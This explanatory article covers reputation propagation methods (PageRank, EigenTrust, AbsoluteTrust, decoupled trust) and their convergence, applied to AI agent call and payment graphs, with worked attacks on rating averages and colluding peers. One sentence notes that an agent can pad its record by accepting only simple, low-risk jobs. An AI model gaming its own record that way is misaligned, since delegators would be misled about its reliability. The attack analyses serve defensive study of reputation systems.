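# Reputation Propagation over Agent Interaction Graphs: PageRank, EigenTrust and Topic-Specific Trust

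## How a graph of interactions becomes a reputation score

Reputation propagation methods score the members of a network using its records of who relied on whom. A member's score depends on who linked to it, hired it or rated it, and endorsements from high-scoring members count for more. The best-known example is PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed in the late 1990s to rank web pages by the links between them. EigenTrust later applied the same idea to file-sharing networks. More recently, researchers have turned to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks for a user and can call or pay other agents to do part of the work.

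An agent that has to hire an unfamiliar agent needs some evidence about that agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job. Propagation methods compute only reputation, and the delegator still sets the threshold.

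### Why a plain average fails

The simplest reputation score is the mean of an agent's ratings. Online shops score products this way, but *Accumulative time-based ranking method to reputation evaluation in information networks* (2019) notes that malicious ratings from spammers can shift the mean a great deal. The mean gives every rater the same weight, whatever their record.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured how bad this gets for AI agents. They studied ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone record feedback about an agent on a public blockchain, on three chains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The standard's summary function returns a mean. Suppose an agent has n ratings with mean m, and an attacker wants the mean to be τ. One new rating r does it if (nm + r)/(n + 1) = τ, which gives

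r = (n + 1)τ − nm.

The system accepts values as large as 10³⁸, so the attacker can always submit the r that the formula gives. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

A cap on ratings prevents that trick, but an attacker can still raise the average by adding more ratings. If the highest permitted rating is M, raising the mean of n ratings from m to τ takes k ratings of M, where (nm + kM)/(n + k) = τ, or k = n(τ − m)/(M − τ). An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 on a 100-point scale needs ten perfect ones to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. Among feedback that appeared to use a 100-point scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed one more perfect rating to reach 90.

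A median is harder to manipulate, since an attacker must control about half of the ratings to move it wherever they want. But on Base, reviewers whom the study flagged as coordinated supplied 92.6% of all feedback, and removing their ratings left 86.8% of rated agents with none. The study flagged wallets that trace back to the same first funder, so it may have included some honest users whom one platform funded. Even allowing generously for such errors, no formula that treats all raters alike will give a usable score on such data.

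Raters therefore need weights, and one approach sets them by agreement. *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* (2007) measures how far each rater's evaluations are from the current scores, gives distant raters less weight, recomputes the scores and repeats. This works against a minority of spammers, but when coordinated raters supply most of the ratings, the scores move toward theirs and honest raters lose weight. The alternative is to weight each rater by the rater's own reputation. An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard suggests this approach. It warns that averages over unfiltered reviewers are open to spam and fake identities, and says other developers are expected to build reputation systems for the reviewers.

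### Scores that depend on scores

This answer looks circular, since nobody has a score until everybody has one. In the history given in *Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009), the Austrian chess player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed in 1873 to refine tournament results by giving each player the sum of the scores of the opponents he had beaten, plus half the scores of those he had drawn with, and then repeating the step with the new scores. Edmund Landau noticed in 1895 that the ranking could depend on the number of repetitions, so he looked instead for scores that the refinement leaves unchanged apart from a common factor. Scores that an update leaves exactly unchanged are called a fixed point of that update, and every method in this family resolves the circularity by finding one.

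Three later changes led to the modern form. In 1949, John Seeley, a sociologist studying who likes whom, scaled each person's endorsements to sum to one. In 1953, Leo Katz discounted long chains of endorsement. In 1965, Charles Hubbell added a contribution from outside the network.

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) applied these ideas to the web. The obvious measure of a page's importance, its number of incoming links, is easy to manipulate because a short program can generate any number of pages that link wherever its owner likes. It also treats all links equally, although one link from the Yahoo home page, then a main entrance to the web, should matter more than many links from obscure pages.

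### The PageRank equation

Reputation scores for agents start from an interaction graph, in which each node is an agent and each arrow records that one agent called, paid or rated another. Each arrow has a weight, such as the number of calls.

Dividing every weight by its sender's total gives the transition matrix P. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's outgoing weight that goes to agent j, so each row sums to one. If B called A three times and C once, B's row holds 3/4 for A and 1/4 for C. The scaling also matters for security, because an agent can't hand out more influence by making more calls.

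Let xⱼ be the score of agent j. PageRank requires

x = αPᵀx + (1−α)v,

or, for a single agent,

xⱼ = α(x₁P₁ⱼ + x₂P₂ⱼ + …) + (1−α)vⱼ.

The bracket adds up what the other agents pass to j, which is each sender's score times the share of it that the sender directs at j. The superscript T swaps the rows and columns of P, because senders are in the rows and the sum runs down a column. The damping factor α, between 0 and 1 and often 0.85, is the share of the score passed along the arrows. The remaining 1−α is distributed according to the restart distribution v, a list of non-negative shares that sum to one. If v is even, every agent gets the same small amount.

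Without the restart, score can get trapped in a group of agents. Suppose agents C and D call only each other, and B sometimes calls C. Score enters the pair through B and never leaves, so the pair eventually holds all of it. The 1998 report described this problem for web pages, called it a "rank sink", and introduced the restart to fix it. The restart reduces the buildup but doesn't prevent it. Suppose A calls only B, and B calls A and C equally. With α = 1/2 and an even restart over the four agents, C and D together still hold 17/28 of the total, about 61%.

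Agents that call nobody also need a rule, because their rows are empty. A common choice is to distribute their whole score according to v. In the survey *PageRank beyond the Web*, Gleich (2014) notes that authors often make this choice without saying so.

### Three agents

Agent A calls only B. B calls A and C equally often. C calls only A. Set α = 1/2 and let the restart be even, so that each agent receives (1/2)(1/3) = 1/6 regardless of its callers. The equation becomes

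A = B/4 + C/2 + 1/6
B = A/2 + 1/6
C = B/4 + 1/6.

To solve it by repetition, start everyone at 1/3, put those values into the right-hand sides, and feed the results back in.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.385 | 0.354 | 0.260 |
| Fixed point | 15/39 ≈ 0.385 | 14/39 ≈ 0.359 | 10/39 ≈ 0.256 |

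Substituting the last row back into the three equations gives the same row. A ranks first because it has two callers, one of which sends it all its calls. B has only one caller, but that caller is the top-ranked A. Counting callers would tie B and C at one each, but the equation scores C lower because C's only caller splits its calls.

### The random walk, and a point of view

Gleich derives the same equation from an imaginary web surfer. At every page, the surfer follows a random link with probability α or jumps to a page drawn from v with probability 1−α. The PageRank of a page is the long-run share of time the surfer spends there. In a graph of agents, the surfer moves from an agent to one of the agents it called, more often to those it called more, and occasionally jumps to an agent drawn from v.

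A slightly different walk gives the same numbers. Start at an agent drawn from v; at each step stop with probability 1−α, otherwise follow an arrow. The score of an agent is the probability that the walk stops there. A walk of this kind takes α/(1−α) steps on average, which is one step at α = 1/2 and between five and six at α = 0.85. The damping factor therefore sets how far an endorsement reaches. (Some papers, among them *Approximate Personalized PageRank on Dynamic Graphs* (2016), write α for the stopping probability, and their 0.15 is the 0.85 used here.)

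Personalised PageRank uses the same equation but concentrates v on one or a few nodes, so the walk always restarts there and the scores are relative to those nodes. The 1998 report gives results with the home page of the computer scientist John McCarthy as the only restart page, and then with the Netscape home page instead. The page of John Mitchell, a member of McCarthy's department at Stanford, was at the 100th percentile when the walk restarted from McCarthy's page and at the 94th when it restarted from Netscape's.

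The effect on the three agents is larger.

| Restart | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at A | 8/13 | 4/13 | 1/13 |
| Only at B | 3/13 | 8/13 | 2/13 |
| Only at C | 4/13 | 2/13 | 7/13 |
| Even | 15/39 | 14/39 | 10/39 |

C ranks last from the viewpoint of A or B and first from its own. The bottom row is the exact average of the three rows above it because the scores depend linearly on v, which means that any mixture of restarts produces the same mixture of scores. Whoever operates the ranking chooses v, and therefore whose view the scores reflect. An even v favours nobody, but it gives a baseline score to every account, including those created a minute ago.

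### Distance, Lipschitz constants and contractions

Repeating the update worked for the three agents. Whether it works in general depends on how one update changes the distance between two lists of scores. We can measure that distance with the sum norm, which adds the absolute differences over all agents, or with the maximum norm, which takes the largest absolute difference. For the lists (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the absolute differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.4 in the sum norm and 0.2 in the maximum norm.

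The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most by which the function can multiply the distance between two inputs. Tripling a number has L = 3. For example, the inputs 1 and 2 are one apart, and their outputs, 3 and 6, are three apart. Adding one to a number has L = 1, because it leaves every distance unchanged.

A contraction is an update with L below one. For example, halving a number and adding one has L = 1/2. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5; starting from −6, it gives −2, 0, 1, 1.5. Both sequences approach 2, the only number the update leaves unchanged. A contraction cannot have two fixed points, because the update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. An L of exactly one does not guarantee convergence or a single fixed point, since adding one has L = 1 and no fixed point.

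One round of the three-agent update turns the two lists above into (0.342, 0.417, 0.242) and (0.442, 0.317, 0.242). Their distance in the sum norm falls from 0.4 to 0.2, a factor of α. In the maximum norm, the distance can grow. If two lists agree on A and differ by 0.1, in the same direction, on both B and C, then after one round they differ on A by 0.075, because A receives score from both callers. With α = 0.85 they would differ on A by 0.1275, more than the largest difference before the update, while their distance in the sum norm would shrink from 0.2 to 0.17. A convergence claim therefore has to name its norm, because the same update can be a contraction in one norm and not in another.

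### What an agent's log holds

PageRank's input is hyperlinks, which are public, free, and either present or absent. Calls between agents differ in all three respects. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) points out that no open, global record of agent calls exists, because each call is private to the two parties. It proposes that callers publish summaries instead. For each agent it used and each type of task, a caller would report the number of calls, the number of successes, and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk, without the text of any request or answer. Logging standards also allow for privacy. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, a shared format for recording calls to AI models, requires any tool that can capture prompts and answers to offer a way to turn capture off, partly for data privacy.

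Agents may also pay for calls, and some of those payments are public. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assembles 157 days of payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request as part of the request. The data include 66.1 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers, worth $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent. A payment is harder to fake than a link, at least when the money goes to somebody else. But the graph doesn't suit PageRank well, because *Anduin* models any party that both buys and sells as two separate nodes. Every arrow therefore runs from a buyer to a provider, and a walk along the arrows would end after one step. *Anduin*'s own ratings let a route run backwards, from a provider to its other customers.

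The matrix P keeps one number per pair of agents, so a legal question and a debugging job from one agent to another add to the same arrow. But *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) argues from software work that competence at one type of task does not reliably carry over to another, and that checks on the result range from a quick automated test to costly expert review. Separating the calls by subject requires knowing what each was about, and often nobody outside the call does. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) calls arrows with hidden content "blind edges". It sets two weight multipliers as design choices: 0.3 for blind edges in experiments, and 3 for arrows that come with payment for a delegated task.

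Finally, a matrix built from call counts ignores failures. If B calls C ten times and nine of the calls fail, C still gets credit for all ten. Counting only successes would help, though an agent can still pad its record by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns. Each edge's weight has to be chosen before the equation can be applied, and EigenTrust bases it on each peer's own tally of good and bad downloads.

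## EigenTrust: ranking peers by their own ratings

In peer-to-peer networks such as Gnutella, people download files directly from each other's computers, or peers, and no central server checks the files. In the early 2000s, malicious peers answered almost any search with decoy files that were corrupt or did not work. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed identifying malicious peers rather than bad files, because one malicious peer can produce any number of bad files. The algorithm is PageRank with arrow weights based on the results of past downloads and a restart that goes to a few peers trusted in advance.

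### The algorithm

Each peer i keeps a tally for every peer j from which it has downloaded:

sᵢⱼ = satisfactory downloads − unsatisfactory downloads.

A fake file, a tampered file or an interrupted transfer can count as unsatisfactory. Peer i then sets its negative tallies to zero and divides the rest by their total, which gives its row of the transition matrix:

Pᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / (sum of max(sᵢₖ, 0) over all peers k).

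A peer with no positive tallies has an empty row, which EigenTrust fills with the restart distribution v, giving equal shares to the pre-trusted peers and nothing to anyone else.

Peer i can judge a peer k that it has never met by asking the peers it knows and weighting each answer by its trust in the peer who gave it. Its trust in k is then Pᵢ₁P₁ₖ + Pᵢ₂P₂ₖ + …, which is one multiplication by P. Asking the peers that those peers know adds another multiplication. If the ratings connect the network well enough, every peer arrives at the same trust values after many rounds, whatever opinions it started from, so these values can serve as scores for the whole network.

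The last step adds PageRank's restart, whose share Kamvar and colleagues write as a instead of 1−α:

x = (1−a)Pᵀx + av.

Here is a network of five peers, in which M and N are partners who vouch for each other.

| Downloader | Record | Row of P |
|---|---|---|
| A | B: 8 good, 2 bad; C: 3 good, 1 bad; M: 3 bad | B 3/4, C 1/4 |
| B | A: 4 good; C: 4 good | A 1/2, C 1/2 |
| C | A: 3 good; M: 1 good | A 3/4, M 1/4 |
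| M | N: 1 good (invented) | N 1 |
| N | M: 1 good (invented) | M 1 |

M has cheated A but once sent C a good file, which makes the pair a rank sink. With a = 0.2, the result depends heavily on where the restart goes.

| Restart | A | B | C | M and N together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Even | 0.181 | 0.148 | 0.135 | 0.535 |
| Only at A | 0.403 | 0.242 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
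| Half at A, half at M | 0.202 | 0.121 | 0.089 | 0.589 |

An even restart still leaves M and N with more than half of the score. Restarting only at A cuts their share to 18%, and if C withdrew its one good rating, they would have zero. New accounts also start at zero when the restart goes only to A, so a peer with a bad record gains nothing by returning under a new name. But if the operators choose M as a pre-trusted peer by mistake, the pair scores higher than under an even restart. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. They leave how best to choose them to later research.

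### Who holds the scores

A file-sharing network has no central computer to run this calculation, but the peers can share the work. Each peer that has downloaded from peer i sends i its own score multiplied by the share of its rating that goes to i. Peer i adds these numbers up, applies the restart to get its new score, and sends its own contributions to the peers it has downloaded from. Most pairs of peers never exchange files, so each round takes few messages. Only the pre-trusted peers need to know that they are pre-trusted. Their scores don't obviously reveal them either, since in simulations they scored above average but rarely highest.

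A peer that computes its own score can lie about it, however. EigenTrust therefore has other peers, called score managers, compute the score. A hash function, which turns any input into an effectively random number, maps the peer's identifier to a point in an abstract space. The peers divide this space among themselves, and whichever peer covers the point becomes a manager. Using several hash functions gives each peer several managers. The managers collect the peer's ratings of others and run the rounds for it. Anyone who wants the score asks all of them and takes the majority answer. Since peers cannot choose their position in the space, a peer cannot arrange to manage itself or a friend.

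Kamvar and colleagues warn that a collective of more than 40% of the network could influence the scores despite the majority vote, but smaller collectives can also corrupt some of them. If a share q of peers colludes and managers are chosen at random, at least two of a peer's three managers are colluders with probability 3q²(1−q) + q³, which is 10% at q = 0.2 and 35% at q = 0.4. Using fifteen managers lowers these figures to 0.4% and 21%, so extra managers help much more against a small collective than against a large one.

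### What the simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in a simulated network of 63 good peers, 3 of them pre-trusted, plus malicious ones. The setting favoured the malicious peers, which connected to the ten best-connected peers and answered a large share of popular queries. Good peers also made mistakes, sending a bad file 5% of the time.

In a test with 20 good peers and no malicious ones, always downloading from the highest-scoring peer eventually sent one peer virtually every query it could answer. Early luck determined which peer it was, so it changed from run to run. When the chance of choosing a peer was proportional to its score, the busiest peer handled 8% of downloads, compared with 5% if downloads were split equally. Both rules blocked bad files equally well, and the other experiments used the proportional rule. The proportional rule sends 10% of downloads to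 peers with a score of zero so that newcomers can earn a reputation.

The attacks grew more sophisticated from one experiment to the next. In the simplest, malicious peers always sent bad files and praised anyone else who did. In another, they formed a ring in which each gave its whole rating to the next, but this gained them almost nothing. With 40% of peers malicious, about 87% of downloads were bad when peers chose sources at random, and about 10% were bad with EigenTrust. The share without EigenTrust can exceed 40% because malicious peers answer many queries and a downloader keeps trying until it gets a good copy. Good peers' mistakes account for half of the remaining 10%, and the downloads reserved for zero-score peers probably explain much of the rest.

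The published curves extend to 70% malicious peers, but the simulation assumes that the score managers always compute correctly. A malicious collective that large would control most of the managers. The results for more than about 40% malicious peers therefore apply to EigenTrust run on a trusted server, and are weak evidence of how the distributed version would perform.

Attackers did better when they mixed good files with bad. With 20 malicious and 53 good peers, bad downloads peaked at 28%, when the attackers sent good files half of the time. They did best by splitting into two groups. Spies sent only good files and gave all their ratings to partners who sent only bad ones. To cause about 5,000 bad downloads, this team had to provide 400 good uploads, while the peers that mixed their own files needed more than 1,000.

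Kamvar and colleagues concede that a peer sending a virus once in every hundred uploads would still look excellent, with a tally of 98 after a hundred downloads. The tally counts failures but doesn't measure how much harm they do.

With 1,000 peers, EigenTrust's scores stopped changing noticeably in under ten rounds. The calculation in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) took 47 rounds on real ratings from two Bitcoin trading sites, but it continued until the change was below one millionth.

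### What scaling throws away

In the five-peer example, A has downloaded three bad files from M and has never met N, but its row has a zero for both. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling cannot distinguish a bad partner from a stranger. They suggest that a peer choosing a source could combine the global score with its own ratings. This would at least keep it away from peers that had cheated it before, but A's bad experience with M would still not be passed on to other peers.

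Cutting each tally at zero also helps a peer that spreads its cheating across many customers. Suppose M serves ten customers once each and cheats seven. Three customers hold a tally of +1, and the other seven hold −1, which becomes zero, so M collects three endorsements and no penalty. If one customer had made all ten downloads, the tally would be −4 and M would get no endorsement. Kamvar and colleagues expect any peer that sends mostly bad files to lose all its positive ratings in the long run, but that requires the same customers to come back.

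Scaled ratings are also relative, so a peer that has found only one source gives it its entire vote, even if that source is mediocre. *Absolute Trust* (Awasthi and Singh, 2016) illustrates the problem with five peers who have rated each other between 0 and 1.

| Rated peer | Ratings received |
|---|---|
| A | 0.6 from B, 0.6 from C |
| B | 0.3 from A, 0.3 from C, 0.4 from D, 0.4 from E |
| C | 0.4 from A, 0.4 from B, 0.2 from D, 0.2 from E |
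| D | 0.5 from A, 0.1 from B, 0.1 from C, 0.5 from E |
| E | 0.7 from A, 0.7 from B, 0.8 from C |

Both of A's ratings are higher than any that B, C or D received. Yet scaling each rater's ratings and repeating the update without a restart puts B first, with about a quarter of the total score, and A last, with about 15%. D's ratings show why. D has rated only B and C, at 0.4 and 0.2, so after scaling B receives two-thirds of D's vote for a poor rating. The example is a little unfair to EigenTrust, whose tallies are totals and so reflect how much good service a peer has given. A's two ratings are also little evidence. But the example shows that a scaled score mixes quality with the number of raters and with how few alternatives those raters had tried.

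AbsoluteTrust, the method that Awasthi and Singh propose, drops the scaling. A peer's local rating is the average quality of the files received, on a scale from 1 for all bad to 10 for all good. Two averages then determine its score t. One, m, is the mean of the ratings it received, weighted by the raters' scores. The other, s, is the mean score of those raters, again weighted by their scores. The formula is

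t = (mᵖ sᵠ)^(1/(p+q)),

and in their simulations p = 3 and q = 1, so the ratings count for more than the standing of the raters. Applied to the table above, these settings give E about 0.64 and A about 0.53, with the other three below 0.40.

The scores now have a fixed meaning, so a peer can refuse every source below a cut-off, which Awasthi and Singh set at 5.5 on the ten-point scale. Under EigenTrust, if every peer offering a file is malicious, the downloader learns only which one is least bad. Dropping the scaling also reduces the number of messages, because changing one rating no longer alters the rater's other ratings.

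### Replacing the pre-trusted peers

EigenTrust's successors also tried to remove its dependence on a hand-picked set of peers. PowerTrust (2007) keeps the scaling but replaces the pre-trusted peers with the most reputable peers in the network, called power nodes, which it finds and updates as it runs. This removes the need to know anyone in advance, but an attacker can become a power node by behaving well for long enough. Awasthi and Singh simulated a network where 10% of peers were malicious from the start and others behaved well until they had built a reputation, then turned malicious. Under PowerTrust, the share of good downloads fell rapidly once the peers that turned malicious made up about a quarter of the network, because some of them had become power nodes.

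AbsoluteTrust has no privileged peers. In simulations with 100 peers and 10,000 downloads, Awasthi and Singh found that it delivered more authentic files than EigenTrust or PowerTrust against lone attackers, turncoats and colluding groups. However, the formula gives a perfect score to two strangers who vouch for each other, a weakness these tests did not isolate. If M and N give each other 10 and nobody else has rated them, then m = 10 and s = t, so t = (10ᵖtᵠ)^(1/(p+q)), which gives t = 10. The proof that AbsoluteTrust has a single set of scores assumes that ratings link every peer to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and the pair breaks that assumption. In the EigenTrust example, the same two peers would have scored zero without C's rating. The original convergence proof also covered only small errors in the scores, and Awasthi and Singh (2016) set out to generalise it in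 *Generalized Analysis of Convergence of Absolute Trust in Peer to Peer Networks*.

EigenTrust's successors have not done better than it on real ratings. Wu and Konstantinidis ran all of these methods on ratings from Bitcoin-OTC, with 5,881 members, and Bitcoin-Alpha, with 3,783. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen high-reputation member above a low-reputation one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

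| Method | Bitcoin-OTC | Bitcoin-Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EigenTrust | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| PowerTrust | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| AbsoluteTrust | 0.46 | 0.56 |

AbsoluteTrust did about as well as chance. The comparison is limited because Wu and Konstantinidis took the "high" and "low" labels from the members' ratings, not from a separate record of who cheated, and because it did not measure resistance to attack. Still, AbsoluteTrust's advantage in its designers' simulations did not carry over to these data.

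### Good service and honest ratings

Every method so far uses a single score both to predict how well a peer will serve others and to set how much the peer's ratings count. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by arguing that peers who are honest about the files they provide are also likely to rate honestly. Awasthi and Singh accept the same assumption as long as peers are not competing. EigenBench, which ranks language models by their judgements of one another, also relies on this assumption.

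EigenTrust can fail when peers provide good service but give dishonest ratings. In its simulations, spies earned high scores by sending only good files, then used those scores to raise their partners' scores. A seller with excellent service can similarly gain by rating its rivals badly. *Decoupling Service and Feedback Trust in a Peer-to-Peer Reputation System* (Swamynathan, Zhao and Almeroth, 2005) therefore gives each peer separate service and feedback ratings. After A downloads from B, A rates B's service, and this rating is weighted by A's feedback rating. A then compares its experience with the ratings B received earlier. Peers whose ratings match A's experience get a 1 towards their feedback rating and those who disagree get a 0, again weighted by A's feedback rating.

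The simulation had 500 peers making 50,000 transactions. Separate ratings brought only a small improvement when each peer was either honest in both serving and rating or dishonest in both. The next test added strategic peers to a network in which 40% of peers were malicious. Half of the strategic peers served well but rated falsely, and the other half did the opposite. In this network, separate ratings led to far fewer bad transactions than a single score. However, the method judges honesty by agreement between ratings, so bad transactions rose sharply once malicious peers made up more than half of the network.

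In a later version, Swamynathan, Zhao and colleagues (2007), in *Globally Decoupled Reputations for Large Distributed Networks*, give explicit formulas and test them on logs from Maze, a file-sharing system with more than 1.4 million users. Write FR(j) for peer j's feedback rating, and let fₖⱼ be 1 if j's experience matched k's rating and 0 if not. Then

FR(k) = average of fₖⱼ × FR(j) over the peers j that have assessed k.

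Service ratings use the same kind of average, with each customer's satisfaction in place of fₖⱼ. Both formulas divide by the number of raters instead of their total weight, so a rater's low feedback rating lowers the score of the peer it rates. A peer that satisfied ten customers, each with a feedback rating of 0.5, gets a service rating of 0.5, the same as one that satisfied five out of ten fully credible customers.

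Applying the feedback formula to its own output also shrinks the ratings each time. If every peer starts at 1 and matches other peers' experience 90% of the time, the ratings fall to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on towards zero, although all the peers are equally reliable. Dividing by the sum of the raters' feedback ratings would stop the decline, but the formula would no longer be linear.

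## When the calculation converges, and how fast

PageRank and EigenTrust use linear updates, in which each new score is a weighted sum of the old scores plus a constant. There is an exact test for whether repeating such an update converges to one answer, and a simple formula gives an upper bound on how long that takes.

### Two failures without a restart

When α = 1, there are no restarts. Suppose A and B call only each other and start with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Each passes its whole score to the other every round, so A's score alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. Scores of 0.5 each are a fixed point, but the calculation reaches it only if it starts there.

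If we add C and D, who also call only each other, the update leaves the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) all unchanged. No score moves between the pairs, so each pair keeps its starting total.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem for matrices without negative entries guarantees a single answer, and convergence to it from any start, if the graph is connected and aperiodic. A graph is connected if every agent can reach every other by following arrows, and aperiodic if the lengths of its closed loops have no common divisor above one. A and B fail the second condition because all their loops have even length. *Deeper Inside PageRank* (Langville and Meyer, 2004) gives Frobenius's test for both conditions together, which the graph passes if some power of P has no zero entries.

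In the first worked example, every agent can be reached from every other, and the loops have lengths two (A to B and back) and three (through A, B and C), which share no common factor. The undamped calculation therefore converges, giving A, B and C scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Graphs built from real logs rarely meet both conditions, because a single newcomer that nobody has called can't be reached from the other agents.

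### Why damping works

Take any two lists of scores, x and y, and let dᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ be their difference at agent i. Both lists receive the same restart, so it cancels, and after one update the difference at agent j is

α(d₁P₁ⱼ + d₂P₂ⱼ + …).

Its absolute value is at most α(|d₁|P₁ⱼ + |d₂|P₂ⱼ + …), because terms of opposite sign can only cancel. Now add these limits over all agents j. Each |dᵢ| appears with the weight α(Pᵢ₁ + Pᵢ₂ + …), which equals α because row i sums to one. Therefore

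new distance ≤ α × old distance

in the sum norm, and the update is a contraction with factor α. It cannot have two fixed points. It does have one, because each round moves the scores at most α times as far as the round before, so the moves add up to a finite distance and the scores settle. This is the Banach fixed-point theorem, and Krishanamachari and Rajesh use it in the same way for agent rankings.

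The contraction proof makes no assumption about the shape of the graph or which agents receive the restart. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) instead applies Perron–Frobenius to the damped matrix, which performs the whole update, including the restart. That matrix is connected and aperiodic if the restart reaches every agent. EigenTrust's restart reaches only the pre-trusted peers, so the contraction proof is safer to rely on.

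With α = 0.85 and an even restart, A's score in the oscillating pair goes 0.7, 0.33, 0.6445, and its distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 0.85 every round. The two separate pairs now have a single answer too, but the restart determines how the total score is split between them. If t is the total score of A and B, then t = αt + (1−α) × (their share of the restart), so t equals their share of the restart. Damping makes the answer unique without adding any evidence about which pair is more reliable.

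### Totals and averages

The proof relied on each sender's outgoing weights summing to one. Some designs scale the incoming weights instead. Let Rᵢⱼ be the share of j's incoming weight that comes from i, so that the shares arriving at j sum to one, and let bⱼ be a baseline score for j. The update becomes

xⱼ = α(x₁R₁ⱼ + x₂R₂ⱼ + …) + (1−α)bⱼ.

The bracket is now a weighted average of the scores of j's callers. If two lists of scores differ by at most m at every agent, their averages differ by at most m, so the update is a contraction with factor α in the maximum norm. The distance can grow in the sum norm. For example, if α = 0.85 and one agent is the only caller of ten others, a difference of 0.1 in its score becomes a difference of 0.085 in each of theirs, or 0.85 in total.

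The choice of scaling also changes what the score means. With outgoing scaling it is a total, so every additional endorser raises it. With incoming scaling it is an average, so an agent with one caller that scores 0.8 does as well as an agent with a hundred such callers. Endorsements from many low-scoring fake accounts therefore lower an agent's score, although a rival could use the same accounts to do harm.

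Incoming scaling also needs baselines that differ between agents to produce a ranking. If every agent has the same baseline b, then every agent scores b, because αb + (1−α)b = b. Incoming scaling can spread outside information through the graph, but unlike PageRank, it cannot extract a ranking from the calls alone. With α = 1, the update uses no outside information and becomes a consensus process, in which agents average their neighbours' values until they agree. *The PageRank Problem, Multi-Agent Consensus and Web Aggregation* (2013) compares PageRank with consensus. Averaging suits signals that come from outside, such as bad feedback. Wu and Konstantinidis average bad feedback over the agents that an endorser vouched for, and prove in the maximum norm that this step converges.

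### The exact condition

Every contraction converges, but an update can converge without being a contraction in a particular norm. The three-agent update, for example, can increase distances in the maximum norm and still converges. Repeating x → Mx + b converges to one answer from every start exactly when the spectral radius of the matrix M, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one. A number λ is an eigenvalue of M if M turns some non-zero list z into λz. If |λ| is one or more, two starts that differ by z differ by λᵏz after k rounds, so they never converge to the same answer.

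For PageRank, M is αPᵀ. The contraction proof shows that none of its eigenvalues exceeds α in absolute value. One of them equals α, because P maps the all-ones vector to itself and a matrix has the same eigenvalues as its transpose. The spectral radius is therefore exactly α whenever the rows of P sum to one.

The error often shrinks faster than by a factor of α per round. The scores always sum to one, so the errors sum to zero, which removes the eigenvalue α from the calculation. Taher Haveliwala and Sepandar Kamvar proved in 2003 that the second eigenvalue of the damped matrix is at most α in size. Eldén (2003), in *A Note on the Eigenvalues of the Google Matrix*, gives a short proof of the stronger result that if P has eigenvalues 1, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, the damped matrix has eigenvalues 1, αλ₂, αλ₃ and so on.

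To see why for an eigenvalue λ other than 1, suppose Pᵀz = λz. Multiplying by Pᵀ preserves the sum of a vector's entries, so the sum for z equals λ times itself and must be zero. The restart distributes 1−α times that sum, which is also zero, so the damped update multiplies z by αλ.

Damping works most slowly in the two failure cases. Two separate pairs give P a second eigenvalue of 1, and the oscillating pair gives it an eigenvalue of −1, so in both cases the error is multiplied by exactly α each round. Langville and Meyer write that the damped matrix's second eigenvalue is strictly below α for any connected graph. But its absolute value, which sets the speed, is strictly below α only if the graph is also aperiodic, as the oscillating pair shows.

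The matrix for the three agents has eigenvalues λ₂ = (−1 + i)/2 and λ₃ = (−1 − i)/2, both of size 1/√2, so at α = 0.85 the error is multiplied by about 0.60 each round. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) has a three-node example with the same rate, α/√2, but adds that λ₂ is very close to 1 on real web graphs, so the rate there is close to α.

### How many rounds

If the calculation starts from a list of zeros, the error in the sum norm after k rounds is exactly αᵏ, as Gleich shows. This is because k rounds account for all walks of fewer than k steps, and a random walk that stops with probability 1−α at each step lasts at least k steps with probability αᵏ. If the calculation starts from the restart distribution, the error is at most 2αᵏ.

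For an error of 10⁻⁴ at α = 0.85, αᵏ must fall to 10⁻⁴, so

k = ln(10⁻⁴)/ln(0.85) = 9.210/0.1625 ≈ 56.7,

or 57 rounds. The factor of 2 for a start from the restart distribution adds four more.

| α | Rounds to 10⁻⁴ | Rounds to 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 57 | 114 |
| 0.95 | 180 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 1,833 |

The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so a larger network needs no more rounds to reach the same total error, but that error matters more there. Among a million agents the average score is 10⁻⁶, so an error of 10⁻⁴ that fell on one agent would be a hundred times the average score. Reducing the total error to 1% of the average score takes 71 rounds for a thousand agents and 114 for a million.

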